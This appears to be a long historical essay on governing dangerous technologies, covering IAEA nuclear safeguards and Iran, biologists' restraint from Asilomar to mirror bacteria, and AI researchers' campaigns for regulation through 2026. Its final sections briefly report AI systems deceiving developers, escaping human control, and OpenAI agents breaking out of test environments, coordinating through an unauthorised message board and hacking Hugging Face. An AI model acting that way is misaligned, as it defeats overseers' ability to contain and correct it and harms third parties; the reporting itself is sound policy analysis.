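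The delegates agreed to let a country keep the plutonium it needed for research and for reactors it was running or building. The agency could require the country to deposit only the excess. The agency never used this power, which was a remnant of the idea of international ownership.

Bhabha was right that the system was unequal, but his remedy was weaker inspection for every country outside the nuclear powers. India's later history shows that weak inspection could allow a country to develop a nuclear explosive. Canada had agreed to supply India with a research reactor before the agency existed, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but no inspectors checked. In May 1974, India exploded a device made with plutonium from that reactor and described the test as peaceful.

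### How safeguards work

The agency's inspectors start from a government's declaration of what nuclear material it has, where it keeps it, and how each plant is laid out. The government then reports whenever material arrives, leaves or changes form. Inspectors compare the declared design of each plant with the actual building, because a hidden pipe could carry material around the measuring points.

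Inspectors then count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and take samples for laboratories to analyse. With portable detectors, they can measure the radiation from an item and get a rough idea of what is inside without opening it. Because checking everything would take too long, they choose items at random, so that an operator cannot know which ones are safe to tamper with.

Between visits, inspectors rely largely on seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera over a storage pond records whether anyone has moved fuel. Together they provide an unbroken record, which inspectors call continuity of knowledge, so that earlier measurements can still be trusted. If a camera fails or a seal breaks, inspectors may have to measure the material again.

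How often inspectors return to a site depends on how quickly a country could turn the material there into a bomb. They aim to check separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium about once a month, spent fuel every three months, and natural or low-enriched uranium once a year. The agency has roughly 300 inspectors for the whole world. In 1946, one estimate was that a single enrichment plant of the Oak Ridge type would need that many.

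The staff compare their findings with what the government declared and ask it to explain any discrepancy. If it cannot, the Director General reports to the Board, which now has 35 members. The Board can find the country in breach of its obligations and refer it to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies.

Inspectors judge the importance of a discrepancy by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture.

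| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

The IAEA's threshold of eight kilograms of plutonium is reasonable for someone designing a first bomb, since the Nagasaki core weighed 6.19 kilograms. Some critics think the threshold is too high, because an experienced designer could build a bomb with less.

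### The limits of accounting

The hardest plants to safeguard are those that dissolve spent fuel and extract the plutonium. Their material balance, the comparison of what enters with what leaves or remains, is never exact, because plutonium sticks to pipes and goes out with the waste, and nobody can sample a tank of radioactive liquid with perfect accuracy. Take a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, with a measurement error of 1 per cent:

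- 8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg
- 80 kg ÷ 8 kg = 10 significant quantities

Accounting alone therefore cannot rule out the loss of 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. Nor can the inspectors raise an alarm at every shortfall of that size, because a plant that has lost nothing will often show one by chance. Suppose that 80 kilograms is the standard deviation of the error, and that the inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft and accept false alarms in 5 per cent of years without one. A theft would then have to reach about 3.3 standard deviations, or 264 kilograms, for them to have that chance of detecting it.

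Closing the books every month helps inspectors catch smaller thefts. A month's throughput is about 667 kilograms, so the error falls to 6.7 kilograms and the smallest theft they can reliably catch falls to about 22 kilograms. But a thief could take less than that each month, and a badly calibrated instrument will be wrong in the same direction every time, so its errors add up over the year.

Large discrepancies occur even in plants where nobody suspects theft. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its older plant at Tokai had accumulated a shortfall of about 200 kilograms of plutonium over a quarter of a century. Officials attributed most of it to plutonium in the waste and to errors in estimating how much had arrived in the spent fuel.

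At such plants the agency therefore also relies on inspectors who can stay on site around the clock, watch the pipework with their own instruments and analyse samples in their own laboratory. A thief would have to get the plutonium past these checks as well as hide its loss in the accounts. The UN's experts recognised the difficulty in 1946 and decided that an international body should manage such plants itself. The IAEA monitors them closely instead of managing them, which lowers the risk of theft by an operator but gives no protection against a government that openly tells the inspectors to leave.

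### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

At first the agency could inspect only the projects it helped and those that governments chose to submit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, greatly expanded its inspection work. Members that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 promised never to acquire one and to accept agency safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five that had (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) kept their weapons and agreed to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All members had a right to peaceful nuclear energy.

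The treaty extended the inequality Bhabha had complained about to almost the whole world. Most governments accepted it, many because they feared a neighbour having nuclear weapons more than they feared being inspected. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

Inspections under the NPT covered more facilities but gave inspectors less access. The agency's 1956 statute had promised them "access at all times to all places and data" in projects the agency supported. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries worried about the cost of inspection and the loss of commercial secrets, so the standard NPT agreement limited routine inspections to agreed points in declared plants. In effect, inspectors checked the accuracy of what a government had declared and seldom looked for anything it had left out.

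### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

Iraq showed how much that approach could miss. It had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they counted the reactor fuel and found none missing. In other buildings at the centre, and at secret sites elsewhere, Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium for a bomb.

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up the programme and allowed the inspectors to go anywhere. That summer they found huge magnets for separating uranium isotopes. The Manhattan Project had used this method at Oak Ridge, but other countries had long since abandoned it as wasteful. Iraq had also begun a plan in 1990 to make a single bomb from the highly enriched fuel the inspectors had been counting, but the war interrupted the work.

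Iraq had used an old technology, whereas the consultants of 1946 had worried that inspectors would miss new ones. The inspectors had adequate equipment, but they had no right to inspect neighboring buildings, and member governments had given them little intelligence about where to look.

The Board responded first by confirming that the agency could demand a special inspection of an undeclared site. The agency demanded one in North Korea in 1993, after chemical analysis of plutonium samples had contradicted the country's account of how much it had extracted. North Korea refused, and the Board reported it to the Security Council, which did not force it to comply. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT and tested a bomb in 2006.

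In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, which each country can choose to accept. A government that does so must also declare its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and its workshops for making centrifuge parts, including places with no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two when they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to look for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to remove from a building. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force.

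This is the closest the agency has come to the search for secret mines and plants that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report envisaged. Inspectors with these powers would probably have had a much better chance of finding Iraq's programme. But the protocol is voluntary, and the countries that cause most concern can refuse it or stop applying it.

### Iran at the end of 2026

Iran belongs to the NPT and applied the Additional Protocol twice, the second time until February 2021. At the time, it was enriching uranium far beyond the needs of its only nuclear power station, at Bushehr. Iran says its programme is peaceful, while the agency and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003.

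On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined in. Seventeen months later, inspectors had still not seen the plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. Diplomats suspected it was in a network of tunnels that had been among the targets.

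The missing uranium is more worrying. Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, by an estimate that EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) dates to the day the bombing began. If all of it was at 60 per cent:

- 440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235
- 265 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

This matches the warning from Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, that the stock could supply as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Inspectors should check such material every month. By November 2026 they had been unable to check Iran's stock for seventeen months, and nobody outside Iran could say with confidence where it was.

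A second war began on 28 February 2026. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports further hits on nuclear facilities, but another account says there were no major strikes on them. The Board demanded access in June but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). Two weeks later, Grossi expected inspectors to return under an interim agreement between Washington and Tehran. The Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reports Iran's reply that they could come only after a final agreement. In the following months, the inspectors gained access only to Bushehr, which the bombing had not damaged.

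In November, Iran explained to the agency why it was refusing inspections, citing what it called "persistent, explicit, and public threats" from the American president to attack its nuclear sites (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). It also argued that the United States, as a Board member, would learn what inspectors found and might use it to choose targets (The Jerusalem Post, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany called this stonewalling and said there was no technical obstacle to a visit. By the middle of the month, talks were deadlocked and members of Iran's parliament were debating whether to leave the NPT (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

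Stalin's Soviet Union faced the same risk in 1946. Iran's fear is reasonable, since its enemies have bombed it twice in nine months. But a country hiding uranium could use the same fear as an excuse, and the agency cannot tell whether Iran is doing so until its inspectors get in. The attacks damaged the country's known enrichment plants and ended the monthly checks from which the rest of the world had learned how much nuclear material Iran had.

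### Did the agency contain the bomb or spread it?

The favourable view of this history rests partly on how few countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 Kennedy feared that fifteen or twenty-five might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do in 2026. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991, and inspectors then spent years checking its production records to establish that it had hidden nothing. No other body could have done this as credibly. The inspectors also detected North Korea's false declaration in 1992, fourteen years before its first nuclear test.

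The agency's share of the credit is harder to judge. American alliances gave West Germany, Japan and South Korea less reason to build bombs, and the United States pressed several of its allies to abandon their plans. Safeguards probably mattered most to undecided governments, which could give up the bomb with more confidence if inspectors were checking that their neighbours had done the same.

Critics reply that Atoms for Peace created much of the problem the inspectors were later sent to solve. India's bomb is their best example. The United States also gave Iran its first research reactor, which started up in 1967, and North Korea's plutonium reactor closely resembles a design that Britain had published. Thousands of foreign scientists trained in the laboratories of the nuclear powers, and some later worked on weapons.

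The blame for these examples lies mostly with the governments that exported the technology in the 1950s and 1960s. They made their deals directly with other governments, often before the agency had any safeguards to apply. Soviet help to China's bomb programme and French help to Israel's, which were among the most important cases, did not involve the agency. The agency did lend respectability to the idea that every country should have a nuclear programme, but it has been worth having as a check on programmes that would have existed anyway.

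The main weakness of IAEA inspections is that the NPT lets a country enrich uranium or extract plutonium as long as it declares the work and admits inspectors. The country may also leave the treaty with three months' notice. It can therefore come within weeks of having enough material for a bomb while inspectors correctly report that none is missing. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report described this weakness in 1946, before the IAEA existed, and under its plan any national enrichment plant would have been a violation in itself.

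## Biologists and the control of dangerous research, from Asilomar to mirror life

By the time the nuclear physicists could campaign in public, a government already had the bomb. Biologists have tried three times to limit dangerous work in or near their own field, from a different starting point each time. In the 1970s, university researchers postponed some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. A few years earlier, scientists had helped persuade the United States to give up biological weapons. A treaty followed, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it. Since 2024, biologists have been asking the world not to create "mirror" bacteria, which do not exist yet.

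| | Recombinant DNA | Biological weapons | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled it | University laboratories, mostly on public grants | Governments and their armed forces | A few publicly funded research groups, which had early projects |
| Did it exist? | The method did; most of the worrying experiments were still plans | Yes | No |
| What scientists asked for | A pause on certain experiments | An end to the weapons | A promise never to create it |
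| What governments or scientists agreed | Containment rules, 1976 | US renunciation, 1969; treaty, 1972 | Statements, refusals by funders, a US federal funding ban |
| Who kept to it | Nearly everyone | The United States, but not the Soviet Union | Everyone, as far as is known in late 2026 |

### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, warned him that the altered bacterium might infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer demonstrated a simple way to move genes into bacteria, which made such work possible in many laboratories.

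In July 1974, Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and giving them genes from animal viruses. They admitted the danger was only a possibility. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

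About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Nobody knew how dangerous the experiments were. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to drop the pause. The participants decided to match the precautions to a rough estimate of the risk. Physical containment ranged from ordinary tidy practice to sealed laboratories. Biological containment meant using strains too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Riskier experiments needed more of both, and a few would have to wait.

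The NIH turned this scheme into guidelines on 23 June 1976, which set four grades of laboratory and banned a short list of experiments. A university that ignored the guidelines could lose its grants. Companies were not required to follow them, though most said they would.

No laboratory is known to have broken the pause, which lasted seven months. The request was modest, since it covered only a few experiments and was meant to be temporary. The scientists making it were leaders of the field who were giving up their own work, whereas Szilard in 1939 had been an outsider asking Joliot to give up his. Most of the laboratories able to do the experiments depended on a handful of public funders, and companies had not yet entered the field. The guidelines came under more pressure after companies did. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for insulin,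 used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team said it had destroyed the material and started again.

Critics objected because the organisers limited the Asilomar conference to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, but it also meant that Soviet scientists could discuss accidental infections while their government was applying recombinant DNA methods to weapons.

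The public was missing too, apart from some journalists and a few lawyers. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and then to lift it. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a board of residents studied it. The board, which had no experts in the field, recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards. Its moderation suggests that the scientists had less to fear from public involvement than many of them thought.

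The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, as research continued without any sign of harm. Most biologists concluded that they had overestimated the danger. The rules were easy to loosen because they were guidelines rather than a law or a treaty. Congress had considered several bills but passed none.

### Meselson and the treaty without inspectors

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, learned about American germ weapons in 1963 as a summer consultant to the government's arms control agency. When he visited Fort Detrick, the Army's biological laboratory in Maryland, and asked why the country wanted such weapons, his guide replied that they were much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson saw this as a reason to stop, because the United States already had nuclear weapons, which few countries could afford, and would only lose by showing the others how to kill on a similar scale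 for less.

Meselson helped organise a petition to President Johnson in 1967, signed by about 5,000 scientists, against the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. It changed little. He had more success with the next administration, because Richard Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, was a former Harvard colleague and read his memoranda. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research on them to defence. The Army then destroyed its stocks.

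Meselson was one of several influences on this decision. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, had asked for a review of the whole policy. Many officers doubted they could ever use weapons that depended on the weather and took days to work. The Army had also embarrassed itself in 1968, when thousands of sheep died near its nerve gas testing ground in Utah. Meselson gave officials who already had doubts an argument based on American interests, and he had the access to make it in private. The physicists who opposed the hydrogen bomb had similar access, but they were asking the government to forgo a weapon it badly wanted.

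The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. An early British draft would have let the UN investigate alleged attacks. The final treaty does not provide for inspectors, and a country that suspects another of cheating can only complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may hold a veto.

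Inspecting biological research would have been much harder than inspecting nuclear energy. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, finds that controlling a technology effectively usually means controlling physical things. Biology has no equivalent of the uranium mine or the enrichment plant. A few cells can grow into a stockpile within days, and the same fermenters can make weapons or vaccines. The US government accepted the lack of inspection because it had already given up its biological weapons and thought they were of little use to anyone else.

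The Soviet government disagreed. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, urged it in the early 1970s to use the new genetics for weapons. In about 1973, after signing the convention, it set up Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Soviet officials readily believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ovchinnikov's advocacy helped to start the programme, much as Meselson's had helped to end the American one, and it also brought money and standing to a field that Stalin's favourites had nearly destroyed.

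In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Meselson, whom the American government consulted, found this explanation plausible for years. He could investigate on site only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1994 his team showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then a senior Biopreparat scientist had defected to Britain and President Boris Yeltsin had admitted the violation of the Biological Weapons Convention.

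Like the Soviet Union, South Africa pursued biological weapons in secret in the 1980s, two biologists point out in Think Global Health, an online magazine. Negotiators worked on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected their draft, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and military secrets. The convention still had no inspectors half a century after it came into force.

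### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" components and its DNA from "right-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. Evolution could not produce one, because it proceeds by small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules at once, but scientists might be able to make one in a laboratory.

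Mirror bacteria could be dangerous because immune systems may not recognise them. Immune systems work largely by fitting their own molecules to those of an invader, and a reversed molecule may not fit, just as a right hand does not fit a left glove. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria could probably also find enough to eat in the wild, because some nutrients have no handedness.

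Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Drugs might protect some people, but nobody could treat forests and oceans. A strain designed to need a nutrient found only in laboratories might be safe at first, but someone else could remove that safeguard.

Most of this is inference, because no mirror organism exists to test. In *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), the evidence on antibiotics looks firmer than the evidence on immunity. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. But some of the sugars that immune systems use to identify threats already occur in nature in both mirror-image forms, so immune systems may detect mirror bacteria better than the warning assumes. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience,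 a British research group, wants laboratories to check this, which they could do without making anything close to a living mirror cell.

Further study may show that the danger is smaller than feared, as it did with recombinant DNA. But a ban on mirror bacteria would mean giving up much less than a ban on gene splicing would have. Gene splicing promised new medicines, whereas the main suggested use for mirror bacteria is making mirror molecules, which chemists can produce in other ways. The World Health Organization likewise sees few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambition (*Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, 2026).

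### The warning of December 2024

Scientists had pointed out the danger in the journal *Science* as early as 1992, with little effect on funders. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that hoped to design and build mirror cells, and European and Chinese agencies paid for related work.

The 2024 warning, also in *Science*, had 38 authors working in nine countries and was supported by a technical report of some 300 pages. Most of the authors had begun as sceptics. Kate Adamala, the lead author, had worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

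They asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating mirror organisms, and funders not to pay for it. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of mirror genetic material. They proposed no new limits on single mirror molecules, which may be useful as longer-lasting drugs, or on most research into ordinary synthetic cells.

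Researchers responded quickly. Two writers in Think Global Health said in 2025 that, to their knowledge, all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. That February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers at a new Asilomar conference signed a call not to create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. Further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester. In July 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported that no group was yet known to be pursuing it.

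Funders and official bodies differ in how far they would restrict mirror-life research. Several American funders have said they will not support attempts to create mirror life. Britain's main public funder, UKRI, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, but it cannot impose one. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for international guardrails well before the technology becomes possible.

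The United States Government (2026) has taken the firmest step so far. One line in a footnote to its 20 July policy on high-risk life sciences research bars federal money for creating mirror organisms. Institutions that receive no federal funds are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy, and stopping all such work in the country would require a new law. The policy generally does not restrict purely computational research, although the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, a briefing for Congress, mentions that artificial intelligence may lower the technical hurdles by improving genome-design tools. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed rules.

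George Church, a Harvard geneticist who signed the warning, doubts that moratoriums work. In Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), he argues that "only the good guys" sign up, and that limits on recombinant DNA backfired by driving the work into private companies. The second claim is weak, because the 1974 pause covered only a few experiments for seven months and the NIH kept funding the field. The Soviet weapons programme is better evidence for his first claim, and it also supports his proposal to track who buys the materials.

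### Where to stop

Scientists who agree that nobody should build a mirror bacterium still disagree about the earlier steps, mainly about whether to build a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of a cell's protein-making machinery. Fady would rather nobody built one, but others see it as a cheap way to manufacture drugs. According to WHO, some scientists regard it as a red line. *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (GESDA, 2026) reports that Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, prefers a few narrow prohibitions to a sweeping framework. Narrow prohibitions are easier to agree on, but they may come too late if they forbid only the final step of building the bacterium.

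The Mirror Life Policy Working Group at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is drafting recommendations on where to set such limits. One of its four chairs is Chenli Liu, who heads a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen and signed the 2024 warning. Chinese participation gives the group an advantage over the American consultants of 1946, who wrote their plan without Soviet colleagues.

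Work that the warning deliberately left alone has meanwhile advanced. Frueh (2026) reports in *The Risks and Benefits of Synthetic Cells* that in 2026 Adamala's own laboratory at the University of Minnesota announced a non-mirror synthetic cell that grows, copies its DNA and divides. The cell poses no danger comparable to that of a mirror organism, but learning to build normal cells from non-living parts is one of the two main advances that a mirror bacterium would require. The other is making larger mirror molecules. In November, Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, still put mirror life ten to thirty years away, the same range that biologists had given soon after the warning.

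## AI researchers' campaigns for international regulation, 2023-2026

Unlike the biologists who warned against mirror life, AI researchers started campaigning when companies were already selling the technology and spending billions of dollars on the next version. Since 2023 they have asked for a pause, for binding limits and for international checks. In autumn 2026 governments signed two voluntary declarations, and the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents. No treaty yet limits the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

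### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not do so quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. None of the leading companies announced a pause, and Elon Musk, another signer, launched his own AI company that summer. Most of the signers were asking other people to stop their work, unlike the biologists of 1974, who had offered to postpone their own experiments.

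In May, the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. The statement was easier to sign than the pause letter because it did not commit anyone to any action.

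That same month OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. The body would cover only projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. Two days later Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's draft AI law, a remark he soon withdrew. Time reported in June that the company had lobbied to weaken the draft. A company can consistently want strict rules for future systems and light ones for its current products, but OpenAI gave up nothing in 2023 by supporting the future rules.

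Some AI researchers disagreed with the signers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, but he thought the fear of extinction was absurd. Timnit Gebru, who studies the social effects of AI, and three colleagues argued that the pause letter distracted people from harm that companies were already causing.

Governments responded. Rishi Sunak, the British Prime Minister, met the heads of the three companies in May, and in June he announced an international summit. At Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Bengio. But the declaration set no limits, and at a summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain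 declined to sign the final text.

### Western and Chinese scientists

Bengio and Russell also worked with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who both lead institutes at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The four convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which first met in England in October 2023. At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants recalled that contacts between scientists had helped to avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. They then proposed five "red lines" that no AI system should cross:

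- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help
- taking actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially helping anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
- consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines

The other limits depend on the last one, because a developer can enforce them only if tests reveal what a system can do. The second limit is much harder to apply, because someone would have to decide how much influence is undue.

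When the scientists met in Venice that September, they wanted states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, developers to show that their systems were safe before crossing agreed thresholds, and researchers to work on ways for countries to check each other's claims. Hinton attended a fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, which focused on evidence that AI systems were starting to deceive their users and developers.

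It is hard to trace any government decision to these meetings. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But nuclear command was not among the Beijing red lines, and officials had their own reasons to want such a promise. The meetings did produce a list of dangers signed by prominent scientists from both countries, something the atomic scientists did not have in 1946.

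### The calls of 2025

Researchers asked for more in 2025 with the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, presented at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. The call urged governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people had signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and a few senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The text gave examples of possible limits and left governments to choose among them. This made it easier for people with different worries to sign, but gave diplomats less to work from.

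The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published a month later, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be safe and controllable. Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Zhang signed, as did Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, but the heads of the leading American AI companies did not. The number of signatories later passed 100,000.

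A government enforcing a prohibition of this kind could not inspect laboratories for superintelligence, which does not exist yet. It would have to define the prohibition by a measurable limit well short of superintelligence, such as the amount of compute in a training run, but the statement did not propose one.

Bengio also put his case to governments directly. In September 2025 he briefed a Security Council debate on AI alongside UN Secretary-General António Guterres and computer scientist Yejin Choi, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. By then the General Assembly had created an international scientific panel on AI, which Bengio and Ressa now co-chair. The panel published its first findings just before a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026.

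### Resignations and dismissals

Employees of AI companies had begun protesting publicly earlier. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbade criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts.

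In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger judged the risk from current models to be low and did not resign.

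David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both the company's account and the researchers'. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak recalled hearing that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, an outside group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and responded that talking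 to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee may break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. An outsider would need to see the rules and the messages to judge. The dispute matters for regulation whoever was right, because nearly every proposal of 2026 relies on independent evaluators, who learn less about a model if the people who built it are afraid to talk to them.

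### Whether safety staff should leave

The day before OpenAI's announcement, Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The case for following this advice is reasonable. A company with a respected safety team finds it easier to reassure customers and governments, even if managers overrule the team. People who leave can also speak and campaign more freely. Public attention to the risks rose sharply after Coxon's resignation, although several AI systems had recently escaped human control, which would have alarmed people anyway.

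The case for staying at an AI company is that only employees can study its most capable models early or object before a training run begins, because companies use these models internally before releasing them. Work at Los Alamos continued after Joseph Rotblat left in 1944. Similarly, if the most cautious people leave an AI company, less cautious ones may replace them and the company may carry on at the same speed.

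Whether to stay at an AI company or leave probably depends on the person's situation. Someone who has learned something important and cannot get managers to act on it may achieve more outside. If someone whose job is finding faults in unreleased models left, no campaigner could do that work. The dismissals at OpenAI weaken the case for staying, because employees who can be fired for talking to an evaluator have less influence than those who argue for staying assume. Many people leaving at once would put more pressure on a company than a series of single resignations, but no mass departure had followed Bengio's essay by early December.

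### The leaders' call of September 2026

By September AI had become a main subject at the United Nations. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that speakers raised it in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate, up from five statements four years earlier. The centre attributes their alarm to an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

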